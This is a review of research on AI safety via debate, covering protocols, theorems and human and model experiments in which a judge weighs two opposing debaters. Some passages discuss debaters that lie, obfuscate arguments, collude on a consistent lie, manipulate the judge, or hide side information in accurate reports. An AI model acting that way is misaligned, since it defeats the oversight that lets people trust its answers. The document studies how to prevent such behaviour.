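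In the main version, the liar had to announce a false digit before the first pixel was revealed and keep to it. In a harder version, the liar won if the judge settled on any wrong digit, so it could change its lie during the game. The figures below are averages over games where the honest debater moved first and games where the liar did.

| Pixels shown | Judge alone, random pixels | Debate, lie can change | Debate, lie fixed in advance |
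|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |
| 4 | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |

Making the liar commit to one false digit accounts for about half of the improvement with six pixels and more than two thirds with four. A liar who has committed to an 8 must keep defending it when the revealed pixels no longer fit, while an uncommitted liar can switch to a 3. Similarly, in the prime-counting game, each figure Alice gives limits what she can claim next.

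The judge had an easier choice in the version with a fixed lie because it compared only two digits instead of ten. Irving and colleagues allowed for this by playing nine games on each image, one for each false digit, and counting the image as a win for the liar if any of the nine lies succeeded. The judge likewise had to rate the true digit above all nine others to be right on random pixels. The comparison still slightly favors debate, because the honest debater could choose different pixels to answer each lie.

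Most of the successful lies were claims that the digit was an 8 or a 9. These lies were easier to defend because the debaters could reveal only pixels that contained some of the writing, so an honest debater could not disprove an 8 by showing a blank spot where an 8 would have a line.

This was an easy case for debate. The debaters could choose misleading pixels, but each one they showed was real, like the seller's inspection report in Milgrom and Roberts's model, whereas most statements in a verbal debate can be false. An image of a 5 also probably contains more pixels that suggest a 5 than pixels that suggest a 6. And the judge lacked information about the image, not the ability to classify it.

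In *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, Kovařík and Carey (2019) turned the pixel game into a mathematical model. The debaters reveal true facts one at a time to a judge who draws the correct conclusions from them. Each debater does better the closer its answer is to the judge's final belief. The debate leads to the truth if each debater has enough turns to reveal every fact the answer depends on, because the honest debater can then do so whatever the opponent does. With fewer turns, the result can be badly wrong.

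For example, suppose the question is whether an image has an odd number of white pixels, and each pixel is equally likely to be black or white. As long as one pixel is hidden, the judge can only guess, so the debaters do best to answer that the odds are fifty-fifty, even though they know the truth. The halving method would settle the question with a single revealed pixel, because it lets the debaters make claims about parts of the image and challenge each other's claims. In theory, much of debate's power comes from such claims, but people and models can also lie when they make them.

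Irving and colleagues also built a website where people could try a debate game. Two players see a photograph of a cat or a dog and argue about which it is, while the judge sees only a blank space on which they can draw rectangles. The players can say anything, but each can reveal only one pixel of the photograph per game. If Alice lies about the colour of a pixel, Bob can reveal it and win, so if he doesn't, the judge can take her claim as true.

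In one example, Alice truthfully says a small rectangle in an image contains a cat's green eye. Bob, who has to argue that the animal is a dog, says the rectangle shows a blade of grass. Alice points out that grass would continue above and below the rectangle, and the dispute narrows until one pixel can settle it. In informal games at OpenAI, the honest player usually won. But a pixel can settle only a dispute about colour. Two players may agree that a pixel is black and still disagree about whether it is part of a nose or dark fur.

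### Doubts about judges and training

Irving and colleagues spend much of their paper on ways debate could fail, starting with judges who believe what they want to hear. If Alice opens with a falsehood that the judge already accepts, Bob may be unable to convince the judge otherwise. Because a debate follows only one line of argument, Bob's argument may also depend on something that both debaters take for granted but the judge does not believe.

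The 2018 proposal suggests that developers could address unreliable judging by taking a majority vote among judges, giving more weight to people who judge well, improving the instructions, training the judges, or using debate only for questions on which people judge reliably. Experiments with AI debaters did not test whether debate can correct a judge's existing beliefs until 2025 and 2026. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, a later outline of how a developer might argue that a system trained by debate is safe, still depends on the assumption that human input rewards correct answers reliably enough.

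An unbiased judge may still fail to understand the debate. For example, Alice might say that a mathematical proof of several thousand pages has its first mistake on page 1729, and Bob might defend the step with a theorem the judge has never heard of. The debaters can narrow the dispute to a single inference, and the judge may be able to check its logic without knowing what the words mean. If every group of a certain kind has one centre, and this is a group of that kind, then this group has one centre. But it is much less clear whether people can check such steps reliably, or whether a debater could slip in a step that only looks logical.

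When a question is too hard, debaters should be able to say that nobody can settle it within the debate's limit. They would have to defend that claim against an opponent, because otherwise "nobody knows" would win every debate. Irving and colleagues regard justified ignorance as acceptable, but warn that successful lies could be disastrous.

Training could fail even with good judges. Two models might learn to be honest and then, with no lies to expose, lose the ability to expose them. One could then win for a while by lying again. In practice, training also only approximates the best strategies, and nearly optimal debaters might sometimes mislead the judge on purpose. Rewarding models for being convincing also seems like training them to deceive. If developers rewarded both debaters whenever both seemed honest, the two could agree on a consistent lie.

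A very capable model might even manipulate the judge into doing something dangerous. Irving and colleagues think one short sentence is unlikely to be enough to do this, so they would keep statements short and let the opponent point out any attempt. Early readers on internet forums noticed that requiring short statements conflicts with the complexity argument, which allows longer statements for longer questions. A question about a large computer program may then need an impractical number of rounds. If rounds are limited too, debaters will favour programs that are easy to defend briefly, such as fast ones, over programs with a good overall design. Some readers also doubted that the opponent would recognise manipulation in time.

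In *Thoughts on AI Safety via Debate*, posted within days of the proposal, Gordon Worley objected to the rule against changing answers. If Bob's case for Bali makes Alice realise that Hawaii is better than both Bali and her own answer, she cannot say so without losing, and the judge never gets the best answer. This is a drawback when people use a single debate to make a decision. It matters less in training, where a model that could have won with Hawaii has an incentive to open with it next time. Worley allowed that debate could work as part of a larger process in which the debaters change. He also saw no strong reason to believe that judges could reliably deter lying, and the 2018 paper did not contain enough evidence to settle that objection.

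### Using people in place of AI debaters

Because the main uncertainty was about people, researchers could study it before language models were able to debate. Irving and Askell (2019), in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, proposed experiments in which people play both debaters and the judge, and asked psychologists, economists and other social scientists to help design them. OpenAI began hiring social scientists for this work.

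Irving and Askell suspected that debate might help only when judges are above a certain level of ability. Such judges would follow arguments they could not have thought of and correct their biases when a debater pointed them out. With weaker judges, debaters would learn to win by exploiting the judges' biases, so debate would make the verdicts worse. Adding more judges could also help or hurt, depending on how accurate each one is. If five judges decide independently and each is right 60% of the time, a majority of them is right 68% of the time, but if each is right only 40% of the time, the majority is right just 32% of the time.

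They admitted that the threshold was only an intuition and might differ between questions. But they thought people might be able to learn to judge better. Research on forecasting had found that some amateurs predicted world events better than many professionals, and that a short course in probability improved people's forecasts for a year or more. Similar work might find or train "superjudges".

A useful experiment has to meet several competing conditions. It needs an answer key, a judge who knows less than the debaters, a plausible wrong answer and some facts that the judge can check. The full argument should be too long for one debater to write out, because otherwise the judge could read it and would not need an opponent. A debater's voice or timing should not reveal the lie, since an AI system might not have the same habits. The game with cats and dogs does badly on this last condition,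 because a judge can ask both players to list as many details as they can in 15 seconds, and the liar will struggle to invent them.

The researchers also tried a few debates between experts in computer science, with a layperson as judge. In one, the judge misunderstood the question and chose the liar. The honest expert could not tell what the judge was thinking, so never corrected the simple mistake. In the next debate, about how fast quantum computers can solve a certain kind of logic problem, the judge could ask questions throughout. Each expert could quote one sentence from Wikipedia, but anything else they said could be false. The judge and everyone who later read the transcript identified the honest expert. Irving and Askell did not present this as data, and one debate cannot show that the questions made the difference. The earlier failure does show that an honest debater can lose if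 they do not know what the judge has misunderstood.

Experiments with human experts as debaters are more likely to overestimate how well debate works than to underestimate it. Experts have more practice explaining their subject than lying about it, and many people dislike lying. A model trained only to win would not be reluctant to lie if lying worked. The experiments would therefore need debaters who had practised deceiving judges, and even then researchers could not be sure the debaters had found the most convincing lie.

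## Obfuscated arguments and the protocols built to defeat them, 2019 to 2026

In the second half of 2019, a team at OpenAI ran the kind of trials Irving and Askell had called for, with people as both debaters and judges. The team developed better rules for debate, but also found a way of arguing for false answers that none of those rules could stop.

### Trials with human debaters

For the debates described in *Writeup* (2020), Barnes, Christiano and colleagues took their questions from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short, tricky problems that need little mathematics. One question is whether the water level rises, falls or stays the same when a floating ice cube with a large air bubble inside it melts. It stays the same, because a floating object pushes aside its own weight in water and the air weighs almost nothing. One debater honestly defended the right answer, and the other defended a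 wrong one. The team's target was for judges to be right more than 90% of the time after reading for at most ten minutes, but the report gives no measured accuracy.

At first the debaters took turns writing up to 350 characters, and paid online workers judged the transcripts. The workers tended to rush, so the team switched to capable, motivated judges who could question the debaters. Even when these judges spent about an hour on a debate, the results were unreliable.

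Dishonest debaters ignored questions, pretended not to understand them, or replied with questions of their own. Judges lost track of which objections a debater had answered. A dishonest debater could also frame the problem wrongly and then make only true statements within that framing. An honest debater who spent the debate attacking the framing did worse than one who had presented a case first.

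The team therefore introduced a fixed format. Both debaters simultaneously write a short argument of two to four claims, then object to parts of each other's. A debater can concede an objection or challenge it. The next round deals with only one challenged objection, so changing the subject no longer works. Whoever wins the last round wins the debate.

Narrow disputes made ambiguous wording more useful to dishonest debaters. In a debate about an iceberg with an air bubble, the dishonest debater argued that when the air escapes, the iceberg sinks lower and its displacement (the volume of water it pushes aside) increases, so water spills out of the tub. But "the iceberg" could mean the ice alone or the ice and the air together. The displacement of the ice alone does increase, but the air no longer takes up space below the surface, so the combined displacement stays the same and no water spills.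 The dishonest debater could use whichever meaning suited the claim under attack, and the honest debater had only 250 characters to explain the switch.

The team's solution was cross-examination. Developers can save a copy of an AI debater when it makes a statement. The opponent can later ask the copy what the statement meant, and the copy does not know which part of the argument has since been attacked. If the copy answers that "the iceberg" means the ice alone, the honest debater can attack the step from displacement to spilling. If it answers that the air counts too, the honest debater can attack the claim about displacement. If it answers differently each time, the honest debater can show the judge the contradiction. Human debaters cannot be copied, so their rules let them go back and replay the debate when an answer surprises the opponent.

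In theory, cross-examination expands the problems debate can solve from PSPACE to NEXP, a larger class that includes problems whose solutions are far too long to read in full. Barnes and colleagues found cross-examination promising in several examples but did not measure its effect.

In *Debate update* (December 2020), Barnes and Christiano describe more tricks and the rules they added to stop them. Some debaters made only true claims that together suggested something false, so each round now also includes the question of which answer the claims support. Others kept returning to the same question so that the debate never reached a point the judge could decide, so a debater now loses a small part of its score when it chooses the next point.

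Debate needed a new scoring rule to avoid rewarding overconfidence. Suppose an event has a 98% chance of happening. The honest debater says 98%, and the liar says 99.99%. If the judge picks whoever gave the higher probability to what actually happened, the liar wins 98% of the time. Under the new rule, a debater's score depends on the logarithm of the probability they gave to the actual outcome. The liar then scores about 0.02 points more than the honest debater when the event happens and about 5.3 points less when it doesn't, so honesty scores better on average.

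### Errors that neither debater can find

Suppose Bob, an experienced engineer, can tell from the way a bridge moves that it is unsafe. Alice, who is debating him and has to argue that it is safe, claims that the steel is sound and that if the steel is sound, the bridge is safe. Because the bridge is unsafe, one of these claims must be false. The second is false if the steel is sound, and the first is false if it is not. But Bob has not tested the steel, so he does not know which claim to attack.

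Alice can now defend each claim with two more, chosen in the same way. After ten rounds there are 1,024 claims, and exactly one is false. A judge who checked 20 at random would have about a 2% chance of finding it. Bob can only say that the conclusion is wrong and that each claim has roughly a 0.1% chance of being the false one.

This is an obfuscated argument, a long argument with an error that neither the honest debater nor the judge can feasibly locate. Honest debaters sometimes need long arguments too. Suppose the bridge is safe, and Alice's honest case has 1,024 steps that all have to be right. Bob can dishonestly say that there must be an error somewhere, although he cannot find it. Whether a long argument is sound or obfuscated, any step the judge checks is almost certain to be correct. A judge who trusts an argument until somebody finds an error will therefore accept the false one,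 and rejecting all long arguments would mean rejecting the true one.

Barnes and Christiano give a mathematical example, slightly simplified here. Computers can quickly prove that a certain 617-digit number is not prime without finding its factors. A dishonest debater can argue that the number is prime by claiming that it has no factor in the lower half of the possible range and none in the upper half. The honest debater can't tell which claim is false without finding a factor, which nobody had done by 2020. The debaters would need to halve the range about 1,000 times to reach a single number, and an honest debater who guesses which half to dispute each time will almost certainly end up disputing a true claim.

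Barnes and Christiano do not think this example would fool a judge. The honest debater could explain that a mistake in the proof would be much easier to find than a factor of the number, so failing to find a mistake is more reassuring than failing to find a factor.

The physics questions were more worrying because the honest and dishonest arguments looked alike. As far as the team could tell, debaters could build an obfuscated argument for every physics question it studied. Some honest arguments also had around 30 claims before the debaters had written out half of them, and judges often had to be at least 99% sure of a single claim to side with the honest debater.

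Errors can also be hard to find in short arguments. In one of the 2019 trials, Barnes argued both sides of a question about how far water squirts from two pipes. Barnes was fairly sure that without friction the distances had to be equal, because otherwise someone could build a perpetual motion machine. But a short argument based on Bernoulli's principle, which relates a fluid's speed to its pressure, implied that the distances differed, and Barnes could not find the mistake in it.

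The evidence comes from a small team working on a few questions, and the researchers did not systematically test whether other experts could find the errors. Still, the problem arose in practice, in ordinary debates about school-level physics.

Barnes and Christiano concluded that debaters cannot be relied on to find the flaws in large arguments. A judge should trust an argument only if a random search would find an error in it, which requires that the argument be fairly short or that many steps would have to be wrong for its conclusion to fail. They thought that many important decisions could not be justified by either kind of argument. For example, an expert with long experience may have good reason to be 90% sure of something but be unable to write out an argument that a layperson could check.

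### Writing out the whole argument

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) proposes preventing obfuscation by making Alice write out all of her reasoning in steps small enough for a person to judge. Bob reads it and can object to one step, and the judge checks only that step. To say that the steel is sound, Alice has to include the evidence for it, down to claims that a person could assess. Because she can't leave any claim unsupported, Bob can find an error by reading the argument.

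The protocol is "doubly efficient" because it limits the work of both the judge and the honest debater. An honest debater needs only a little more computation than the task itself takes, and can win even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. In the 2018 theorem, the honest debater might need unlimited computing power too. The number of human judgements does not grow with the length of the argument.

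People do not always agree about a step, so the protocol allows for uncertain judgements. Suppose Alice is reviewing research on whether caffeine helps students learn, and leaves out a study because of a flaw in its method. She has to estimate what share of people would agree that the flaw is clear, say three quarters. If Bob objects, human raters judge whether the flaw is clear. Alice wins if the share who agree is close enough to her estimate, and otherwise Bob wins.

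Small errors in such estimates can add up over a long argument. The guarantee therefore depends on a number K, which limits how sensitive the conclusion is to individual judgements:

change in the conclusion's probability < K × largest change in the probability of any judgement.

If a conclusion requires all of 1,000 judgements to be favourable, lowering the probability of each from 100% to 99.9% lowers the conclusion's probability from 100% to about 37%, so K is above 600. If the conclusion depends on their average instead, the same change lowers its probability by only 0.1 percentage points, so K is about 1. The theorem shows that the number of human judgements needed grows with the square of K. With the constants in the published protocol, even a K of 1 would require millions of judgements on the disputed step, so developers could not use the protocol as it stands.

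The proof also assumes that the debaters can predict human judgements accurately. The biggest restriction is that the debaters have to write out the whole argument. For a large computer program, Alice would have to document how and why every part works. This requirement removes much of the appeal of the 2018 version of debate, in which the debaters could settle a huge argument by following a single line of it.

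The judge, at least, can skip nearly all of what Alice writes. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, define a measure called debate query complexity, the smallest number of bits (zeros and ones) that a judge has to inspect to reach the right verdict. Suppose the answer to a question comes from a circuit of a million logic gates, each of which combines two bits into one. Alice writes down the output of every gate, and Bob gives the number of a gate that he says is wrong. The judge reads that number, which takes 20 bits, and then the gate's two inputs and its output. That makes 23 bits in all. For a circuit of s gates, the judge needs at most

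log₂(s) + 3

bits, so a circuit twice as large adds only one bit.

The paper proves that, for every problem debate can efficiently solve, the number of bits the judge has to read grows only with the logarithm of the question's length. However, the proof assumes all-powerful debaters, who can always find an error, so obfuscation cannot occur. Bits are also a poor measure of human effort, because a person may have to read a lot of context to understand one step. The result suggests that the judge's reading need not be the bottleneck. Writing the argument and finding the error are harder problems.

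### Estimating probabilities instead of finding the error

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, returned to debates that follow one branch of an argument, but gave the critic an easier job. Bob no longer has to find the false claim. The debate works as follows:

1. Alice, the prover, breaks her claim into smaller claims.
2. Bob, the estimator, says how likely each of these is to be true.
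3. Alice picks one of Bob's probabilities and says whether it is too high or too low.
4. They continue with that claim in the same way, until they reach one that a person can judge.

If Bob's probabilities leave the original claim in doubt and Alice cannot show that any of them is wrong, Bob wins.

Suppose Alice's argument consists of 100 claims that must all be true, and one of them is false, but neither debater knows which. Bob gives each claim a probability of 99%. Alice cannot show that any of these figures is too low, because she does not know where the error is. In the earlier protocols, Bob would have lost for failing to find the error. Here, Alice must find an error in Bob's estimates. The paper proves that Bob can always produce probabilities that Alice cannot distinguish from the truth, without using much more computation than she does.

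The disadvantage is that Bob can use the same tactic against a true argument. If all 100 claims are true and Bob again gives each one 99%, he is off by only one percentage point on each, so Alice gains little by disputing any of them. But together the small doubts reduce the probability of the conclusion to about 37%, if the claims are independent, and Alice loses although she is right.

To win, Alice needs a more robust argument. Suppose her conclusion holds as long as at least 60 of the 100 claims are true. Bob's 99% estimates then no longer cast doubt on it. He would have to lower many of them to around 60%, and Alice could then pick one and show that it is far too low. In the paper's terms, an argument is stable if small changes in the probabilities of its parts cannot have a large effect on the conclusion. A programmer could get closer to a stable argument by providing many overlapping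 tests of the same behaviour, so that the case for the program does not depend on any one test.

The paper proves that if Alice is right and has a stable argument built from claims she can settle, she can win against any opponent. It also proves that if she is wrong, Bob can win on average, even if her argument is unstable or obfuscated. When stability fails, the protocol may therefore reject true answers, but it should still not reward false ones. Alice needs only one stable argument, and training would give her a reason to look for it, but for some true conclusions there may be none she can find. Brown-Cohen and colleagues consider this acceptable, because an argument that depends on many imprecise human judgements all being exactly right deserves suspicion anyway.

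Another limit is that the second guarantee holds on average over many questions, so Alice could still get away with a falsehood on some of them. The proof also constructs Bob's winning strategy in response to a fixed strategy for Alice, whereas in training both models would be changing.

An earlier preprint of the paper had an error in its main theorem. The preprint defined stability using the probability of each claim given the others, whereas the corrected version, from July 2026, uses the probability of each claim by itself. Three of the paper's six authors, Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun, found and fixed the mistake.

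### Catching a lie by sampling

The same three researchers and Brown-Cohen then designed a simpler protocol for the same class of problems. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) illustrates it with a claim that counts as true if most published papers on the subject are correct and support the claim.

Suppose there are 90 papers, and Alice says that 60 of them are correct and support the claim. If the claim is false, at most 45 do, so she is wrong about at least 15 of her 60. Bob doesn't need to know which ones, because if he picks one of the 60 at random, he has at least a one in four chance of picking one she is wrong about. The debate then continues with the paper he picked.

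If Alice says that only 46 of the 90 papers support the claim, a single mistake would be enough to overturn it, and Bob's chance of finding that mistake could be as low as 1 in 46. The rules therefore let Bob object that the argument is too sensitive to small errors, and Alice loses if he can demonstrate this.

The researchers measure sensitivity with a number ρ, which they call fractional block sensitivity. Bob can always sample in such a way that his chance of picking a false claim is at least 1/ρ. In the example with 60 papers, ρ is 4. If the debate goes through d levels of claims, his chance of reaching a false claim at the end is at least

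1/ρ^d.

If each claim splits into 90 smaller claims, three rounds of splitting produce 729,000 claims at the bottom level. If ρ is 4, a single debate has at least a 1 in 64 chance of catching a lie, and 300 repetitions catch it about 99% of the time.

This protocol has stronger guarantees than prover-estimator debate. It works on each question, not just on average. Honesty is also each debater's best choice whatever the other does (a dominant strategy), so Bob does not need to tailor his strategy to Alice's. Li and colleagues expect this to make training more stable, but they have not tested it on models.

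They also prove that no protocol can do much better if it can use human judgement only to get verdicts on individual questions. The number of verdicts needed to find a false claim then grows in proportion to ρ^d. For Alice's argument about the bridge, ρ is 2 at each of the ten levels, since both claims in every pair have to be true. ρ^d is therefore 2¹⁰, or 1,024, which is no better than checking every claim. This largely confirms what Barnes and Christiano suspected in 2020. To handle delicate arguments efficiently, researchers would have to assume more about how human judgement works, for example that people's verdicts on related questions follow some pattern.

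### What a debater can convey besides the answer

Even a protocol that guarantees the right verdict leaves debaters some freedom in choosing their evidence. Suppose a debater has to show that a drug trial was properly run. Twenty true facts might each help prove it, and the debater can choose the five that also make a rival company look bad. The judge reaches the right verdict about the trial but comes away with a worse opinion of the rival.

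Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026) analyze this freedom mathematically in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*. They show that in doubly-efficient debate, a debater can convey information about an unrelated matter while keeping its reports accurate enough to win. Each report can carry only a little, but the total can grow in proportion to the number of rounds. They propose an additional check for small deviations that persist over many rounds. This check reduces the opportunity but does not remove it, and it gives the judge more work.

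Their theorem concerns how much information the transcript contains, and does not show that a human judge would notice this information or be misled by it. An AI system that simply answers questions can also choose which true things to mention, so the problem is not unique to debate. It matters here because theoretical work on debate has mostly defined success as a correct verdict.

### Debaters who have to learn what the judge accepts

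All of the protocols so far assume that the debaters know, or can accurately predict, how the judge will decide. Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, point out that in training, models have to learn this from the verdicts. They also doubt the complexity proofs' assumption that the main advantage of advanced AI will be raw computing power. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, seems to solve an extremely hard computational problem, but probably does so because it has learned patterns in natural proteins. Barnes and Christiano had likewise warned that debate is better suited to knowledge gained through step-by-step reasoning than to knowledge gained from experience.

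In the model that Lechner and colleagues study, questions arrive one at a time. One debater proposes an answer, the two exchange arguments, and they then see the judge's verdict but never the correct answer. A true answer can lose because its defender has not yet learned which arguments the judge accepts, and the debaters cannot tell from the verdict alone that this is why it lost.

In some constructed cases, opposed debaters never learn to give the right answers, while cooperating debaters learn to do so after a fixed number of mistakes. Cooperating debaters can choose arguments for what the verdict will teach them instead of choosing them to win, as opposed debaters do. This result does not show that developers should replace opposition with cooperation, because the cooperating debaters share the goal of finding the truth, and a developer cannot directly reward them for finding it if nobody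 knows the correct answers. Opposed rewards were meant for models that may not have that goal.

Mistakes by the judge can be even more harmful. For any number d greater than 1, Lechner and colleagues construct problems that debaters can learn after d mistakes if the judge is always right. If the judge gives k wrong verdicts, the number of mistakes grows at least in proportion to d × k. With a d of 20, ten wrong verdicts could cause on the order of 200 mistakes. A program that learns by checking an answer key after each attempt can eventually bring its error rate down to about the share of wrong entries in the key, but in learning by debate, the error rate may stay well above the share of wrong verdicts.

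These are worst cases, in which the wrong verdicts can fall wherever they do the most damage. A careful judge's random errors may well do less harm. But a judge with a consistent bias will repeat the same mistake on the same kind of question, and the debaters have no independent way to discover that the verdicts are wrong.

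## Debates about a text the judge cannot see, 2022 to 2024

The human trials of 2019 produced no accuracy figures. In 2022, researchers at New York University began measuring accuracy by having people argue about short stories. Their first two experiments found no benefit from the arguments. By early 2024, two more experiments with the same kind of question had found a large benefit from debate.

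### The QuALITY reading test

All four experiments took their questions from *QuALITY* (Pang, Parrish and colleagues, 2021), a reading test. Hired writers read a text of up to 6,000 words, usually a science-fiction story, and wrote questions with four possible answers. Some test readers then had 40 seconds to search the text for an answer, while others had unlimited time. A question counted as hard if most of the timed readers got it wrong but the untimed readers could answer it. About half of the 6,737 questions were hard, and a majority vote of three new untimed readers was right on 89% of those.

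Debate researchers kept two of the four answers, the right one and a tempting wrong one. They could create an information gap by hiding the story from the judge or giving the judge too little time to read it.

In one story, an alien ship has trapped some travellers, and the question is what the ship mainly cares about. The right answer is delivering them unharmed to its masters, and the wrong answer is delivering them unharmed to bounty hunters. The writer who defended the wrong answer quoted the ship's plea that its masters would be displeased by damaged passengers, and argued that this is how bounty hunters think. The quotation is real, but the story never mentions bounty hunters. Unless judges can search the story themselves, they depend on the other side to point this out.

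### Two experiments without a benefit

In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) hired 14 experienced writers. For each answer, a writer who had read the story wrote one argument of up to 500 characters and picked one to three short quotations. Writers earned a bonus whenever a judge chose their answer, and the bonus was five times as large for wrong answers, which are harder to defend. The 194 judges were online workers who could look at the story for 90 seconds.

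Some judges saw only the story, some also saw both sides' quotations, and some saw the quotations and the arguments. In about half of the questions, the wrong answer had tempted both hurried and careful readers. Judges answered these questions correctly 68.0% of the time with the story alone and 73.3% with the quotations, but adding the arguments brought no further improvement (71.7%).

Judges were slightly more likely to choose an answer if its argument was longer. In a survey of 91 judges, 21 said they had ignored the arguments, or stopped using them, because they found them misleading. The two writers had also worked independently, so neither rebutted the other's argument.

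The follow-up, *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), therefore added a round of rebuttals by ten professional writers. The researchers chose the best 16 of 32 judges, gave them up to five minutes with the story for each decision, and let them abstain. After the rebuttals, judges who saw the arguments were right 72.2% of the time and wrong 20.7% of the time. Those who saw only the quotations were right 74.8% of the time and wrong 17.5% of the time. When the researchers changed the payments so that abstaining was the best choice unless a judge was at least 75% sure, the error rate was between 13% and 14% in both conditions. None of the differences between judges with and without arguments was statistically significant.

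Poor writing does not seem to be the reason. The researchers rated a sample of the arguments by comparing them with the best case each side could have made. The average ratings were above 7 out of 10, and at least 85% of the rebuttals addressed the opposing argument. But some of the questions, such as those about a story's mood, were open to real disagreement.

Both experiments tested whether written arguments help a judge who already has the quotations that two opposing writers selected. The arguments added nothing, but a judge may still gain from hearing two sides, because the quotations are part of what a debate provides.

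### Skilled human debaters

For *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael and colleagues recruited 19 people, 12 of them undergraduates on the university's debate team, who took turns as debaters and judges. The judges could not read the story. In 91% of the debates, they began with a confidence between 45% and 55%, so they knew almost nothing about the answer.

Both debaters wrote their opening statements simultaneously, so that the dishonest one could not tailor a case to the honest one's. After that they took turns. Each speech was limited to 750 characters, of which up to 250 could be quotations from the story. The judge could ask questions after every round and decided when to stop. Because dishonest debaters often took longer to write, the software showed the judge both speeches only when both were ready.

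The judges tried to maximise the score

log₂(p) − 0.05t,

where p is the probability they gave to the right answer and t is the number of times they asked for another round. A judge who stops immediately scores about −0.15 with 90% on the right answer, −1 with 50%, and −3.3 with 10%. The cost of extra rounds discouraged judges from continuing until they had seen most of the story.

Judges were right in 84% of the 154 debates and 74% of the 96 consultancies. The adviser in a consultancy could write and quote twice as much per turn as a debater. Debates took 2.7 rounds on average and consultancies about 4. Dishonest advisers fooled the judges 40% of the time. Judges' scores averaged −0.89 in debates and −1.24 in consultancies. In consultancies, they would have scored better on average by answering "50%" at the start and stopping there.

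A gap as large as the one between 84% and 74% would arise by chance about 4% of the time. The researchers introduced consultancy partway through the project, so the mix of participants differed somewhat between the two conditions. When they allowed for differences between judges, the result was still only just significant.

In about half of the failed consultancies, the judge could not get the adviser to reveal the decisive evidence. The honest debater had overlooked helpful evidence in about half of the failed debates, and in a quarter of them the judge stopped after the opening statements, before either side could respond to the other. Better debaters and more patient judges might avoid many of these errors. But judges were right only 88% of the time even when they were at least 95% confident.

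Debate had no advantage when the language model GPT-4 replaced the human experts. Judges were right in 78% of debates and 80% of consultancies. GPT-4 quoted about a third as much new text per round as the human debaters did, often repeated earlier quotations, and seldom engaged with its opponent's arguments. Consultancy did well partly because judges could easily tell when a GPT-4 adviser was defending the wrong answer. They were right 87% of the time in those cases, but only 74% of the time when it defended the right one.

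### Models that choose their most persuasive draft

A few months later, Khan and colleagues got a much better result from model debaters. In their main experiment, two copies of GPT-4-Turbo debated for three rounds. Several design features made it harder to win by trickery or luck.

- **Checked quotations.** A program compared each quotation with the story, ignoring punctuation and capital letters, and marked it as verified only if the words matched exactly. Judges were to trust only verified quotations. The check catches invented text, but not a real sentence taken out of context.
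- **Simultaneous turns.** In every round, each debater saw only the earlier rounds, so neither had the advantage of replying last.
- **Swapped order.** Model judges sometimes changed their verdict when the two answers changed places. The researchers therefore had them judge every debate twice, once in each order.
- **Equal length.** Model judges also preferred longer arguments. Each debater could write up to 150 words per round and an adviser in consultancy up to 300, so the judge read about the same amount either way.

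Each debater wrote 16 drafts of every argument. Another copy of GPT-4-Turbo, which had not read the story, estimated how likely each draft was to persuade a judge, and the draft with the highest estimate went into the debate. The researchers used this selection method instead of training the debaters. The method needs no answer key, so developers could also use it on questions that nobody can answer yet.

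Twenty-one people judged debates and consultancies on 47 questions, and GPT-4-Turbo judged the same questions.

| Judge | Question and answers only | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 48% | 54% | 76% |

The 60% comes from a separate set of 24 questions, so the 28-point gain for people is approximate. GPT-4-Turbo was right 92.5% of the time when it could read the story, so debate closed about 60% of the gap between knowing nothing about the story and having the full text. People judging debates came close to the 89% accuracy that Pang and colleagues had measured for readers of the story. However, Khan and colleagues had picked unusually clear questions, on which readers would probably score higher than 89%.

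### Persuasive liars and persuasive truth-tellers

Selecting for persuasiveness could simply have produced better liars. To find out, Khan and colleagues held a tournament among 20 debaters, which were four models with different amounts of drafting and revision. They rated each one on the Elo scale from chess, where a player with rating E₁ should beat a player with rating E₂ with probability

1 / (1 + 10^((E₂ − E₁)/400)).

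Every debater had one rating for defending right answers and another for defending wrong ones. A 100-point lead in rating corresponds to winning about 64% of the time. The rating for right answers was generally higher, and the gap was larger for the more persuasive debaters. When copies of the same model debated each other, judges were more accurate with the more persuasive models.

In consultancy, by contrast, judges became less accurate as advisers chose from more drafts, and advisers defending wrong answers gained more than those defending right ones. Khan and colleagues suggest that the models' earlier training had made them good at defending true answers, so the extra drafts mainly helped them find ways to mislead. In a debate, the honest side can use its own extra skill to expose such tricks. The stronger debaters also used longer and more reliable quotations, which probably helped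 the side with more of the story in its favour.

A model in training learns from the difference between the rewards for honesty and for lying. *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Protocols* (2025) therefore argues that average accuracy is the wrong measure for consultancy. Suppose the reward is the logarithm of the judge's belief in the adviser. A judge who believes honest advisers 80% of the time and lying ones 60% of the time gives honesty an advantage of log(0.8) − log(0.6), or about 0.29. A more sceptical judge, who believes honest advisers 60% of the time and lying ones 40% of the time, gives honesty an advantage of about 0.41, even though both judges are right in 60% of cases. This problem does not arise in debate, where one side loses whatever belief the other gains.

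Choosing among 16 drafts applies much weaker pressure than training a model to win, and 32 drafts brought no further gain. The debaters had also learned to be honest in earlier training, so they sometimes conceded when they had to defend a wrong answer, which makes the judge's task too easy. The researchers reduced this by choosing tempting wrong answers and rewriting the instructions, but a model willing to deceive might defend wrong answers better. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) later trained debaters on the same reading test.

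### Why the results changed

Michael and colleagues suggest several reasons why their debates succeeded where those of Parrish and colleagues had failed. Their debates had no fixed end, so a debater always had to expect another reply. Their judges could ask questions and could not read the story. The later experiment by Khan and colleagues provides a check on some of these explanations.

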